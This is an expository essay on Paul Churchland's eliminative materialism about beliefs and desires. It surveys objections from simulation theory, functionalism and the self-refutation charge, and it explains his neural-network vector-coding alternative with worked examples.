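# Paul Churchland's eliminative materialism about beliefs and desires

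## Churchland's thesis and his claim that everyday psychology is a theory

Eliminative materialism is the view that our ordinary picture of the mind, in which people act on beliefs, desires, hopes and fears, is a badly mistaken theory and that such states do not exist. Its best-known defence is Paul Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). He opens by calling common-sense psychology "a radically false theory" and predicts that a completed neuroscience will displace both its principles and the things it takes to exist. He suggests that people might one day use the new science to understand one another, and even to describe their own inner lives. At the time, he presented this as a serious possibility, not an established result.

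Churchland uses the term "folk psychology" for the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires, fears, intentions and similar states, together with the generalisations that the practice relies on. The core states are those that Bertrand Russell called propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition. A proposition is roughly what a "that" clause expresses. For example, believing that it is raining and hoping that it is raining are two attitudes to the same proposition.

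The idea that everyday psychological concepts belong to a theory came from Wilfrid Sellars. In 1956 he told a story about ancestors who could talk only about behaviour, until a man named Jones explained his neighbours' conduct by supposing that silent episodes, modelled on speech, went on inside them. In this story, the concept of a thought began as a hypothesis rather than a discovery made by looking inward, though Sellars believed the hypothesis was correct. Paul Feyerabend argued in 1963 that common sense conceives of mental states as non-physical, so if materialism is right, there are no mental states of the kind common sense describes. Richard Rorty proposed in 1965 that sensations might be discarded as other entities had been, and James Cornman coined the name "eliminative materialism" in 1968 when writing about Rorty. Churchland thought that by 1981 resistance to materialism centred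 on beliefs and desires rather than sensations, and he applied the eliminative argument to them.

### Reduction and elimination

William Lycan and George Pappas pointed out in 1972 that Rorty had made two incompatible claims: that sensations do not exist, and that they are nothing but brain processes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, William Ramsey uses light and demons to explain the difference between reduction and elimination. Physicists discovered that earlier ideas about light were wrong or incomplete, but they still accepted that light exists and identified it with a form of electromagnetic radiation. This was a reduction, because the new theory explains the old one and keeps its entities. People also used to explain bizarre behaviour by demons. Modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome contain nothing that resembles a malevolent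 spirit, so demons were eliminated, meaning that we now say they never existed.

Showing that "belief" is a poor scientific category would not show that there are no beliefs. Botany has no use for the category "weed", yet weeds exist. A new theory may also keep some of the old theory's entities and rework others. Stephen Stich, once a leading sympathiser with eliminativism, came to doubt that any principle settles how wrong a theory must be about a thing before we conclude that the thing does not exist. His doubt is as much a problem for confident defenders of belief as it is for Churchland.

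Churchland treats the mind-body problem as a question about what will happen to folk psychology once neuroscience is complete. He lists four possible answers. Identity theorists expect folk psychology to be reduced to neuroscience, with mental states turning out to be brain states, as light turned out to be electromagnetic waves. Dualists expect no reduction, because they think folk psychology describes a non-physical domain. Functionalists also expect none, because they define a mental state by its causal role. Materials quite different from brains could fill that role, so no theory of one material can replace the description. Eliminative materialists expect no reduction because they think folk psychology is too confused to be reduced. The other three groups all expect beliefs to survive, though they disagree about what beliefs are.

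### The laws of folk psychology

The argument that folk psychology is a theory starts from the fact that ordinary people explain and predict one another's behaviour remarkably well by citing beliefs and desires. Churchland argues that such explanations presuppose laws, at least rough ones. "She took an umbrella because she wanted to stay dry" explains very little unless people generally do what they think will get them what they want. Since we constantly explain each other's behaviour this way, we must share many such laws, most of which we never state. Philosophers call this view the theory-theory. The meaning of a word like "desire" also depends on these laws, which connect desires with beliefs, circumstances and actions.

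Many philosophers had seen in the attitudes' link to propositions a mark that separates minds from anything physical. Churchland finds the same structure in physics. The phrase "has a mass in kilograms of n" becomes a definite description of a body when a number replaces n, and "believes that p" becomes a definite description of a person when a proposition replaces p. Physical laws generalise over numbers and exploit the arithmetical relations between them. Psychological laws generalise over propositions and exploit the logical relations between them. In slightly simplified wording, his law from mechanics is:

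> For any body x, force f and mass m, if x has mass m and a net force f acts on it, then x accelerates at f/m.

His law connecting desire, belief and action is:

> For any person x and propositions p and q: if x desires that p, believes that if q then p, and can make q true, then x will make q true, unless x has conflicting desires or prefers another strategy.

If a net force of 10 newtons acts on a body with a mass of 2 kilograms, then f is 10, m is 2, and the law gives an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared. The psychological law can be applied in the same way, with p as "Anna stays dry" and q as "Anna carries an umbrella". Suppose Anna desires that p, she believes that she will stay dry if she carries an umbrella, and there is an umbrella by the door. The psychological law predicts that she will carry it, unless she would rather keep her hands free or wait for the rain to stop.

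We get the answer for the moving body by division. For Anna, we get it from the logical relation between her desire and her belief. She wants the "then" part of the conditional she believes, so according to the law she will do what the "if" part describes. Because p and q are variables, the same law covers a politician who wants to win an election and believes that cutting taxes will win it. Laws in physics can need an "unless" clause too. The classical gas law does, because it fails at very high pressures and densities.

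### Other minds and introspection

Treating folk psychology as a theory gives a simple answer to the sceptical question of how anyone can know that other people have minds. On this view, we adopt the hypothesis that they have beliefs and desires because it explains and predicts their behaviour better than its rivals do. We do not deduce their mental states from their behaviour or generalise from our own case. Churchland says a Martian with a very different psychology could justifiably reach the same conclusion about us.

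On Churchland's account, introspection has no special authority either. When you notice that you believe something, you apply a learned concept to an inner state, and your report is only as good as the theory that supplies the concept. People who looked up at night were once certain that they saw a sphere of stars turning around them, but they were describing what they saw in the terms of a false theory. Our certainty that we have beliefs could be the same kind of mistake.

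There is experimental evidence that introspection goes wrong, though not quite in the way Churchland needs. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, describe a study in which shoppers rated an array of garments without knowing that they were identical. The shoppers heavily preferred the garments on the right. When the experimenters asked whether position had affected the choice, almost all of them denied it, usually with annoyance or concern for the experimenter's sanity. The shoppers were wrong about what had caused their choice, but the result does not suggest that they were wrong to think they had preferences at all.

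### Simulation in place of theory

Writing down our everyday expectations as laws does not show that people use those laws. From 1986 onwards, Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman proposed that we instead use our own minds as working models of other people's. Similarly, an engineer can predict how a plane will fly by testing a model in a wind tunnel rather than calculating from aerodynamic theory. According to Gordon, we disconnect our decision-making system from action, feed it pretend beliefs and desires that match the other person's, and treat the resulting decision as a prediction. To predict what Anna will do, you imagine wanting to stay dry, decide on the umbrella, and attribute that decision to her. If this is how we understand people, eliminativists seem to have nothing to reject, because there is no theory that could turn out to be false.

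Both camps cite the same experiment, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. They tested children aged three to nine, according to the abstract on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page. In the story, a puppet called Maxi has chocolate in one cupboard, and his mother moves it to another while he is away. The children have to say where Maxi will look when he comes back. The right answer is the first cupboard, since Maxi does not know about the move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) reports that none of the three-to-four-year-olds answered correctly. Younger children typically point to where the chocolate really is, and by about five most get the answer right.

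Gordon reads this as a failure of simulation. A child who has not yet learned to use pretend beliefs in a simulation relies on the facts as she knows them, so she predicts that Maxi will go to where the chocolate really is. Gordon also argues that a child with a theory should cope equally well with true and false beliefs, and that a child without one should make no predictions at all. Stich and Nichols reply that children can acquire a theory piece by piece. A three-year-old may have learned that people act on their beliefs to get what they want, but not how beliefs arise. If she assumes that everyone believes what is true, she will give the same wrong answer. Stich and Nichols conclude that the result fits either view. But they note that the younger children predict Maxi will go after chocolate they have no desire to fetch themselves, which complicates Gordon's reading because it shows them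 allowing for his desires but not his beliefs.

Later work has made even the age uncertain. Some non-verbal tests suggest that children grasp false belief at 13 or 15 months. But Medical Xpress' *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (2021) describes research that used three hiding places and found no reliable understanding before age six or seven. With only two hiding places, a child who thinks only that Maxi will get it wrong reaches the correct answer by elimination.

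Other experiments separate the two accounts better. In one described by Stich and Nichols, two children sat facing each other with a closed box between them, and one looked inside. Most three-year-olds who watched the other child look said that she did not know what was in the box, although they readily claimed to know when they had looked themselves. A child who understood others by simulating them should do better, since she gains knowledge by looking. The error makes sense if the child has not yet learned the generalisation that seeing produces knowledge.

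Adults make comparable mistakes. In a lottery experiment, people who had been given a ticket asked for $1.96 on average to sell it back, while people who had picked their own asked for $8.67. Stich described the experiment to large undergraduate classes, and almost nobody predicted the behaviour. If the students had used their own decision-making systems to simulate the choice, their predictions should have shown the same difference. A simulation theorist can answer that imagining that you hold a ticket doesn't closely reproduce holding one, so the students' systems received the wrong input. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), many researchers now think people use both tacit theory and simulation, though they disagree about which plays the larger role.

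Eliminative materialism may not depend on whether theory theory or simulation theory is right. Ramsey argues that it requires only that we share concepts of mental states, which set conditions that anything must meet to count as a belief or a desire, and that nothing in the world comes close to meeting them. We can deny that cherubs exist, for example, though hardly anyone has a theory of them. Simulation theorists can hardly deny that we have the concepts. Goldman, himself a simulation theorist, accepted that ascribing a belief by simulation assumes a prior understanding of what a belief is.

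The same point is also a reply to critics who argue that folk psychology is not a theory because people use it for so much besides explanation. Van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat*, compare it to a collection of technologies, which might fall out of use without anyone refuting them. They may be right about how the practice would end, but whether beliefs exist is a separate question.

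Churchland's argument loses some of its force, however, if he treats folk psychology as a set of concepts rather than a theory. He criticises it much as one would criticise a research programme, for what it fails to explain and how little it has progressed, but concepts alone aren't expected to explain or progress. An eliminativist who gives up the claim that folk psychology is a theory therefore has to show directly that nothing in us meets the conditions for being a belief, and philosophers disagree about how demanding those conditions are.

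### Norms of rationality

Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, hold that folk psychology describes how a rational agent ought to think. For example, someone who believes that p, and that if p then q, ought to believe that q. On this view, a person's failure to do so does not make the principle false, and a neuroscience that only describes what neurons do could not replace such principles.

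Churchland answers by comparing this principle to the classical gas law. Read as a law, the principle is that a person who believes that p, and that if p then q, will believe that q, barring confusion or distraction. Under the gas law, a gas with pressure P, volume V and quantity μ will have a temperature of PV/μR, where R is a constant, barring very high pressure or density. The gas law relies on arithmetic, but nobody takes it as a rule for how gases ought to behave. Churchland regards the logical relations between propositions, on which the psychological law relies, as equally a matter of objective fact.

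Churchland thinks norms enter folk psychology only because we happen to value most of the patterns it describes. We do not value all of them. For example, one of its generalisations is that people who lose what they wanted with all their heart are shattered, unless they are unusually strong. He adds that the rationality folk psychology ascribes to us falls well short of any ideal. A deeper account of good thinking might not be about sentence-like states at all, since the brain is already capable of vigorous thought before it learns a language.

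The comparison with the gas law does show that a law can mention logical relations without being a norm. But a person who accepts both premises of a valid argument and rejects its conclusion seems to have made a mistake, while a gas that departs from its law has not. Churchland has to say that the person's mistake consists in breaking standards that we hold and could revise. A philosopher who thinks a state must answer to reasons to count as a belief at all will reject that account, and the comparison gives her no reason to accept it.

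### The charge of self-refutation

Critics have accused eliminativism of refuting itself since at least 1925, when C. D. Broad argued that a view of this kind presupposes misjudgements, which are themselves mental states. In the usual version of the objection, asserting something requires believing it, so anyone who asserts that there are no beliefs has at least one. Churchland discusses a variant about meaning, according to which the sentence that states eliminative materialism is just a string of marks or noises unless it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. If the thesis is true, there are no such states, so the sentence is meaningless and therefore not true.

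The claim that there are no beliefs does not contradict itself. A critic can derive a contradiction only by adding a premise about what asserting or meaning something requires, and that premise comes from folk psychology, which the eliminativist rejects. Churchland illustrates this with an analogy he credits to his wife, the philosopher Patricia Churchland. A seventeenth-century thinker believes that a substance called vital spirit distinguishes the living from the dead. When someone tells him that vital spirit does not exist, he replies that if this were true, the speaker would be dead and his words would mean nothing. This reply assumes the account of life that is in dispute, so it fails even if his opponent cannot yet explain what life is. Eliminativists are in much the same position, because they cannot yet explain what assertion is.

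Paul Boghossian developed a more sophisticated version in 1990 and 1991, which Ramsey summarises. It concerns content, meaning what a belief or a sentence is about. Boghossian maintains that arguments against the content of beliefs work just as well against the content of sentences, so the eliminativist must give up both. But denying that sentences have content relies on robust notions of truth and reference. The eliminativist ends up holding both that nothing has truth conditions and that certain sentences about content are false.

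Michael Devitt and Georges Rey reply that this still begs the question, because it assumes that the eliminativist accepts that the meaning of a sentence lies in the conditions under which it is true. She can reject that view, but then she needs another account of what sentences do. Devitt and Rey think the difficulty of providing one makes eliminativism implausible rather than incoherent. This is still a serious difficulty for Churchland, who states his thesis by calling folk psychology false and would need another way of saying what is wrong with it.

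## The argument that the theory is false, and the defences of it

Churchland gives three reasons to think folk psychology is false. It leaves much about the mind unexplained, it has barely improved in more than two thousand years, and it has no visible connection with the sciences of the brain and body. He grants that it often works, but he thinks we would already be openly sceptical of a theory with this record if we were less attached to it.

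### What folk psychology leaves unexplained

Folk psychology explains almost nothing about what mental illness is, why some people are more intelligent than others, or why we sleep for a third of our lives. It also does not explain how a fielder catches a ball on the run, how memory finds the relevant fact so quickly, or how we see depth from slight differences between the images on our retinas.

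Churchland thinks learning is the worst case for folk psychology, especially learning in infants and animals that have no language. Folk psychology treats learning as handling and storing propositional attitudes. But a child has to learn how to form, store and reason with a rich body of attitudes, just as she learns many other skills. She cannot learn this by using an ability she does not have yet. So some learning must work in another way, which folk psychology cannot describe.

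Jerry Fodor would deny that children learn to form and store propositional attitudes. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he argued that thinking has a sentence-like form from birth. Even if Fodor is wrong, the argument has a limited reach, because if children learn to form and store these attitudes, then adults have them. Churchland can answer that he is only borrowing folk psychology's own description to expose a problem with it. But the problem is still a gap in the theory rather than a mistake about people who have already learned to talk. Churchland himself says that explanatory failures show folk psychology to be superficial at best, but do not yet show it to be false.

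Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, reply that a theory of why people act as they do need not explain sleep or muscular coordination. Scientists have often been wrong about which facts a single theory should explain. People once expected theories of optics to explain facts about vision that belong to physiology and psychology, and this held optics back. Eighteenth-century chemists explained the shininess of metals by the same factors as their ability to form compounds, and critics complained that Lavoisier's new chemistry dealt only with compounds. Churchland treats Lavoisier's chemistry as a model of progress, though it also failed to explain things people expected it to.

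Horgan and Woodward add that psychologists have built detailed theories of perception, memory and learning out of concepts much like belief, desire and judgment. Hochstein, in *When does 'Folk Psychology' Count as Folk Psychological?*, argues that no plausible way of separating folk from scientific psychology lets an eliminativist dismiss these theories as common sense restated in scientific terms. But a theory of memory may owe its success to parts that common sense never contained, so its success doesn't necessarily support everyday explanations of why Anna took her umbrella.

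The gaps would matter more if the processes that folk psychology leaves out also produced the actions it is meant to explain. The shoppers who favoured the garments on the right without knowing it are a small example. Churchland would need evidence that such influences, rather than beliefs and desires, produce most actions.

### Little progress since Sophocles

People once used folk psychology to explain much more of the world. In earlier societies, Churchland writes, people thought the wind could be angry, the moon jealous and the river generous. They meant this literally and made sacrifices to placate the gods. People have confined such explanations to human beings and the higher animals only in the last two or three thousand years. Even there, he thinks, we are hardly better at explaining behaviour than Sophocles was. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos judged research programmes by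 whether they kept producing successful new predictions, and Churchland uses his terms to call folk psychology "a stagnant or degenerating research program".

The fact that we no longer attribute beliefs and desires to winds and rivers is weak evidence that we are wrong to attribute them to people. People can apply a theory too widely at first and still be right about the cases that remain. We stopped explaining storms by the wind's anger once we had a better explanation, but nobody yet has a comparable replacement for explaining a person's behaviour by their anger.

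Horgan and Woodward also doubt that folk psychology has stagnated. They suggest that Europeans in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were more likely to explain conduct by lasting traits of character, while people in the twentieth century often pointed to the situation, and they contrast Jane Austen's novels with John Barth's to illustrate this. People today are also more willing to accept unconscious beliefs and motives. Churchland could grant all this and reply that the core of the theory has not changed. A novelist who explains an act by the pressure of circumstances still assumes that the character wanted something and believed that the act would get it.

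But it is not clear that an unchanging core is a fault. People usually use folk psychology to explain why a particular person did a particular thing. Like detectives and historians, they apply generalisations rather than invent them. Horgan and Woodward point out that everyday causal judgments, such as that a rock shattered a pot or that a camel died for lack of water, have changed very little in a thousand years, and that it would be ludicrous to call them false for that reason. Stagnation in the everyday theory also does not count against the scientific theories that grew out of it, just as the lack of progress in ordinary notions of pushing and pulling is no objection to a physics of forces.

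### Isolation from the natural sciences

In Churchland's view, folk psychology looks weakest when compared with neighbouring sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory, physiology and neuroscience form one connected account of how human beings are built and what they can do. The account is incomplete, but parts of it already explain sensory input, neural activity and the control of movement, and beliefs and desires appear nowhere in it. Churchland allows that folk psychology might one day reduce to neuroscience, but he thinks this is unlikely because of its failures and long stagnation.

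Horgan and Woodward agree that a reduction is unlikely. In an ideal reduction, bridge laws match the old theory's terms with terms of the new one, so that the old theory's main principles follow from the new theory. Nobody designed folk psychology to match neuroscience in this way.

But a theory can be irreducible and true. Donald Davidson had already proposed a form of materialism in which each particular mental event is identical with a particular event in the brain, although no bridge laws connect kinds of mental event with kinds of brain event. Anna's wish to stay dry would be one neural event, and her neighbour's might be one of a very different kind. Both wishes would exist, and each could cause its owner to pick up an umbrella.

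Horgan and Woodward call Churchland's argument fallacious because it ignores the possibility that beliefs and desires are real but irreducible. They are right if he meant to prove that irreducible states do not exist. He can still say that isolation from the other sciences makes a theory less credible, since Davidson's view shows only that an isolated theory could be true. Whether the theory of beliefs and desires is true depends on whether anything in the brain behaves as they should. Horgan and Woodward accept that the theory would be false if the correct psychology turned out to be a radical version of B. F. Skinner's behaviourism, which explains behaviour by a history of reward and punishment.

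### How much the three charges establish

Churchland says that folk psychology is a serious candidate for outright elimination and that he can insist on nothing stronger at this stage. But a few lines later on the same page, he describes it as a theory, "and quite probably a false one". The two statements are compatible, because a theory can be false without being a good candidate for elimination. We might correct folk psychology's laws and still keep its beliefs and desires.

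Horgan and Woodward clarify the gap between falsity and elimination by dividing folk psychology into two parts. One part consists of general principles, such as the law that people do what they think will get them what they want. The other is the claim that our everyday descriptions of people, such as "Anna believes that it is raining", are generally true. If nobody had any desires, the general principles would be empty rather than false, like a law about how unicorns behave. An eliminativist therefore has to attack the everyday descriptions. Unexplained phenomena and slow progress are only indirect evidence against these, so the argument depends mostly on folk psychology's poor fit with neuroscience.

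### The argument from success

Patricia Kitcher, Jerry Fodor and Ran Lahav argue that folk psychology predicts behaviour so well that it must be roughly true. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor imagines a stranger telephoning to invite him to lecture in another state. Fodor accepts and says which flight he will take. The stranger can now predict where Fodor will be on a particular afternoon, and such predictions nearly always come true. Mechanics is our best science of medium-sized objects, but it would be no help in predicting where Fodor's body will be next week. On this argument, the best explanation of the stranger's success is that Fodor really has the beliefs and intentions the stranger attributes to him.

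Churchland suspects that much of folk psychology's success comes from "selective application and forced interpretation". If Anna leaves her umbrella at home, we decide that she must have wanted her hands free rather than give up the law that predicted she would take it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, eliminativists usually reply that people overlook the failures of a favourite theory until they have another. Believers in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, also thought their theory was successful.

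Forced interpretation can make a theory look good after the event, but it does not explain how a stranger picks the right airport in advance. To explain that, Churchland needs folk psychology to be a false theory that makes true predictions. Other false theories have done so. Astronomers who thought the sun went round the earth could predict eclipses. Churchland also imagines how folk psychology might do it. In one of his possible futures, neuroscientists describe thought by states with four or five dimensions, and a sentence that a person would confidently accept is only a one-dimensional projection of such a state. Like a shadow, the projection carries some information about its source, so people who know only the projections can still predict a good deal. But then folk psychology is right about something, and it becomes harder to say whether these states are beliefs under a better description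 or something else.

Some philosophers doubt that we make most of these predictions by attributing beliefs. *Is folk psychology predictive?*, a post on a PhilPapers forum, points out that we expect people to look both ways before crossing a street simply because people do. Morton (1996) rejects the predictive picture in the title of his paper, *Folk Psychology is not a Predictive Device*. Even the stranger might be relying on past experience that people who name a flight usually arrive on it. If so, the success argument loses much of its evidence, but so does Churchland's case that folk psychology is a theory, which began from our skill in using beliefs and desires to explain and predict behaviour.

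### The record of other folk theories

Another argument for eliminativism is based on the record of other common-sense theories, which were badly wrong about motion, the heavens and the causes of disease. The mind is harder to understand than any of these, so it would be surprising if common sense had got the mind right at the first attempt.

In *Matter and Consciousness*, a textbook first published in 1984, Churchland argues that folk psychology probably fails because other common-sense theories have failed. He suggests that it has lasted because its subject is so difficult that even a weak theory is useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the argument from past failures to Churchland's 1981 paper, but he does not make it there. The paper lists several discarded common-sense views to show that common sense contains theories. They include the views that weight is an intrinsic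 feature of a body and that a moving object soon comes to rest when no force acts on it.

The strength of the argument depends on which theories we count. We remember the sphere of the stars because it was a mistake, but we rarely list folk theorising that has survived, such as Horgan and Woodward's example, the judgment that heat boils water. Dealing with other people every day doesn't guarantee that we would have noticed if we were badly wrong about them, since people also pushed and threw things every day and still misunderstood motion.

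A further difficulty for an eliminativist is that the discarded views on Churchland's list give us more reason to expect that folk psychology is wrong about beliefs than to expect that there are none. Physicists rejected the common-sense accounts of weight and motion, but they did not conclude that nothing has weight or that nothing moves. The turning sphere is the only case on the list in which the theory's main entity was rejected too.

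### The functionalist defence

Patricia Churchland argued in 1986 that beliefs seem to have the structure of sentences, and that it is hard to find anything like a sentence among the firing rates and spreading activity of neurons. Zenon Pylyshyn had already objected that neurons are the wrong level at which to look, just as a computer's circuits are the wrong level at which to look for the symbols its program uses. Functionalists agree that a poor match with neurons is not evidence against the existence of beliefs, because they define beliefs by their causal role.

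Paul Churchland complains that functionalists draw their examples from things people have made, such as mousetraps and calculators. If a calculator gives 13 as the sum of 7 and 5, we blame the calculator, not arithmetic. If we treat folk psychology as such a specification, a brain that does not match it counts as faulty, and no discovery could show the theory is wrong. But nobody built brains to a specification, so the theory has to match the brain. He exempts Fodor from part of this criticism, because Fodor thinks we need research to find out which functional description fits us best.

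Churchland's main reply is a story about alchemy. In one version of alchemy, four spirits gave matter its properties: mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac. The spirit of mercury made metals shiny and able to melt, and a metal was mainly a combination of mercury and sulphur. Then Lavoisier and Dalton developed a chemistry of elements and atoms. The alchemists' categories cut across the new ones, so there was no prospect of reducing alchemy to the new chemistry, and chemists dropped the spirits.

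Churchland imagines an alchemist who wants to prevent chemistry from replacing alchemy. The alchemist says that "ensouled by mercury" has always named a functional state, not a ghostly ingredient. A substance is in this state if it tends to reflect light, to melt when heated and to unite with other matter in the same state. He defines the other three spirits similarly, each partly in terms of the rest. Because many different materials can be in these states, he concludes that alchemy describes a level of organisation that chemistry cannot replace. He admits that the theory needs tidying up. He can even claim that alchemists make gold, because anything with the right set of tendencies now counts as gold.

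One could defend phlogiston or the four humours of medieval medicine in the same way, by describing them abstractly. Churchland concludes that functionalists could have defended folk psychology like this "no matter what haywire network of internal states" it had contained. He is right. We can describe anything abstractly, so being able to describe beliefs that way does not count in their favour.

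The story does not show that beliefs are like alchemical spirits. Chemistry replaced alchemy because it explained the behaviour of metals far better, whereas no neuroscientist can yet predict who will carry an umbrella. The alchemist's new definition also makes his claim true, because some substances do shine, melt and combine. But "ensouled by mercury", so defined, explains nothing that chemistry does not explain better. That is a reason for chemists to stop using the category, as botanists do not use "weed", but not a reason to say that nothing belongs to it.

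Churchland extends the parallel to artificial intelligence. He expects that people will eventually build real intelligence, just as nuclear physicists can now make tiny amounts of real gold. But he warns that imitating the outward signs of intelligence may be as poor a method as imitating those of gold.

Churchland also concedes that eliminative materialism is consistent with the view that what matters in a thinking system is its abstract organisation, so the true account of cognition may be functional. He claims that this account, functional or not, will resemble folk psychology about as much as modern chemistry resembles alchemy. Functionalists therefore need to show that belief-like roles belong to the best functional account of us, and evidence about brains could bear on that. De Brigard (2026), in *Gualtiero Piccinini, Neurocognitive Foundations of the Mind*, reviews a collection in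 which Marcin Miłkowski puts a dilemma to anyone who thinks that functional explanations are independent of mechanisms. Either details of the mechanism can confirm a functional theory, in which case the theory is not independent of them, or they are merely consistent with it and lend it no support. By the same reasoning, a functionalist who would welcome the discovery of belief-like states in the brain should worry if researchers look carefully and find none.

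Other defenders, including Terence Horgan, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, argue that folk psychology commits us to very little about what goes on inside the head. On this view, almost anything neuroscientists discover will be compatible with the existence of beliefs. This makes elimination unlikely, but it brings back the worry about the alchemist, who also saved his theory by weakening its claims. These philosophers need to show that people who use the word "belief" in everyday life never meant anything more by it than this view allows.

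### Everyday categories and current neuroscience

Researchers can also revise mental categories one at a time. Paul Griffiths argues that scientists should stop using the general category of emotion, because very different mechanisms produce the states it covers. Fear and anger can be quick, automatic responses with an evolutionary basis, while jealousy and shame depend more on thought and culture. Edouard Machery makes a similar case against "concept", which he thinks covers several kinds of stored information. Neither argument implies that people are never afraid or that they store no information. Critics object that if psychologists had to give up every category with such varied members, they would have to give up "memory" and "inference" too.

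In the collection that De Brigard reviews, Beate Krickel and Mariel Goddu criticise researchers who start from the categories of psychological theories and look for matching brain regions or processes. They would instead define a cognitive category by a developmental mechanism that species share through common descent. Their example is episodic memory, the memory of events one has lived through. They suggest that it develops when young animals begin to move about by themselves, because movement tunes cells in the hippocampus to regularities in the surroundings. This would explain why mammals whose parents carry them after birth later remember nothing of that period. De Brigard objects that wildebeest, giraffes and horses walk as soon as they are born, and that some species that do this are more closely related to us than some of the mammals that do seem to forget their infancy. Krickel and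 Goddu's proposal keeps episodic memory as a category but uses biology to decide what belongs in it.

Belief and desire might fare differently from memory. Dewhurst (2017), in *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, considers them in light of predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. He distinguishes the psychology of propositional attitudes from the broader everyday talk people use to describe and understand one another. A theory of the brain could conflict with the first but not the second. Neuroscientists might then find no use for beliefs and desires, while people still called their friends stubborn, generous or hard to please.

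## Vector coding, the proposed replacement

A defender of beliefs and desires can fairly ask what would replace them. In 1981 Churchland had no theory to offer. Instead, he described three imaginary futures and asked readers to indulge the scenarios' "lack of actual substance". He wanted to help readers conceive of people understanding themselves without propositional attitudes.

In the first future Churchland imagines, a spoken sentence is only a one-dimensional projection of a brain state with four or five dimensions.

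In the second, people discover that the brain structures that organise perception could handle a far richer language than any we speak, and they build one. Its strings are neither true nor false, and they don't entail one another the way sentences do. Within two generations everyone uses it, and attitudes to propositions disappear along with sentences.

Churchland's third scenario begins with the corpus callosum, a cable of about 200 million nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. If each fibre could be in only one of two states each second, the cable could carry 200 million bits a second, while Churchland puts spoken English at under 500. People born without the cable manage with little difficulty, which suggests to him that each hemisphere learns to use whatever signals reach it. Two people with suitable implants might then learn to exchange neural activity directly, and speech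 might die out.

Only the first future bears on whether we have beliefs now. In the other two, people change how they communicate. If our descendants stopped thinking in sentences, that would not show that Anna never believed it was raining. The first future is also the one Churchland later developed. From 1986, and most fully in *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), he replaced its imaginary states with patterns of activity that researchers can measure in brains and reproduce in computers.

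### Patterns of activity

Churchland's simplest example is taste. On the account he used, the tongue has four kinds of receptor, which respond mainly to sweet, sour, salty and bitter substances. A peach excites all four pathways to different degrees, and the brain represents its taste by the whole pattern. We can write this pattern as an activation vector, a list of numbers giving the activity levels of a group of neurons at one moment, such as (7, 3, 1, 1). If the brain can distinguish ten levels on each pathway, four pathways provide 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000, different codes. Physiologists now recognise a fifth basic taste, umami, and a fifth pathway would raise the number to 100,000.

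The four numbers can also serve as coordinates, so that every taste is a point in a four-dimensional state space, with one dimension for each pathway. The space contains every activation vector that the group could produce. Suppose an apricot produces (6, 4, 1, 1) and black coffee produces (1, 2, 1, 8). The peach is 1.4 units from the apricot and 9.3 units from the coffee. Similar tastes have nearby codes, so the code contains information about which things taste alike.

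The same idea applies to colour. McCauley (1993), in *Brainwork*, a review of the 1989 book, points out that when two colours look more like each other than like a third, their neural codes are also closer together. Churchland goes further and says that the feeling of seeing red is a certain pattern of activity. McCauley notes that this looks much like the traditional identity theory. For sensations, then, vector coding gives Churchland a reduction rather than an elimination, because it explains what the feeling of seeing red is without denying that it exists.

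### Computation and learning

On this account, a brain computes by turning one vector into another. Each connection between two neurons has a weight, which is a number for how strongly the first affects the second. A receiving unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. Suppose two input units have activities of 0.5 and 1.0, and both connect to units A and B:

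> Unit A: (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 1.0) = 0.8
>
> Unit B: (1.0 × 0.5) + (−0.3 × 1.0) = 0.2

The weights have turned the vector (0.5, 1.0) into (0.8, 0.2). Mathematicians call this multiplying a vector by a matrix. Most artificial networks then put each sum through a function whose graph is not a straight line. One common function squeezes every sum into the range from 0 to 1, turning 0.8 into 0.69 and 0.2 into 0.55. Another, which many newer networks use, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without such a function, a network with many layers could compute only what a network with one layer of weights can.

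A network learns by changing its weights. Suppose unit A should have produced 1.0 instead of 0.8, an error of 0.2. A simple rule multiplies the error by the activity on each connection and by a learning rate, then adds the result to the weight. With a learning rate of 0.5, A's weights rise from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.45 and 0.7. The same input now produces 0.925, closer to the target. Backpropagation extends the idea to networks with several layers by calculating how much each weight contributed to the final error. This gave Churchland what he had complained folk psychology could not provide, an account of learning that does not require the learner to have sentences.

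Churchland's favourite example was a sonar network that Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1988. It had to tell whether an echo came from a metal cylinder, which stood in for a mine, or from a rock of similar shape. They turned each echo into 60 numbers, which measured the energy in different frequency bands, and fed these to 60 input units. The networks had two output units, for "mine" and "rock", and up to 24 hidden units between the input and output. After training on 104 echoes, the best networks classified all of them correctly, and up to 90.4 per cent of 104 new ones. For that test, the researchers chose training echoes that covered every angle from which the sonar might strike the object. When they chose the echoes at random, the best score on new ones was about 85 per cent.

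Each echo produces a pattern of activity in the hidden units, which corresponds to a point in their state space. Training gradually moves the points for mines into one region and those for rocks into another. Averaging the points in a region gives its prototype, which is the pattern for a typical mine or a typical rock. An echo whose point falls near the boundary between the regions is a doubtful case. Nobody specified which features of an echo mattered, but the network still classified most new echoes correctly.

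However, the researchers gave the sonar network the right answer for every training echo. Children rarely get such help, and neurons probably could not send back the detailed error signals that backpropagation needs. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, describes methods that need no teacher, such as strengthening the connections between units that are active together. The sonar network is therefore better evidence of how a trained brain might represent things than of how it learns to represent them.

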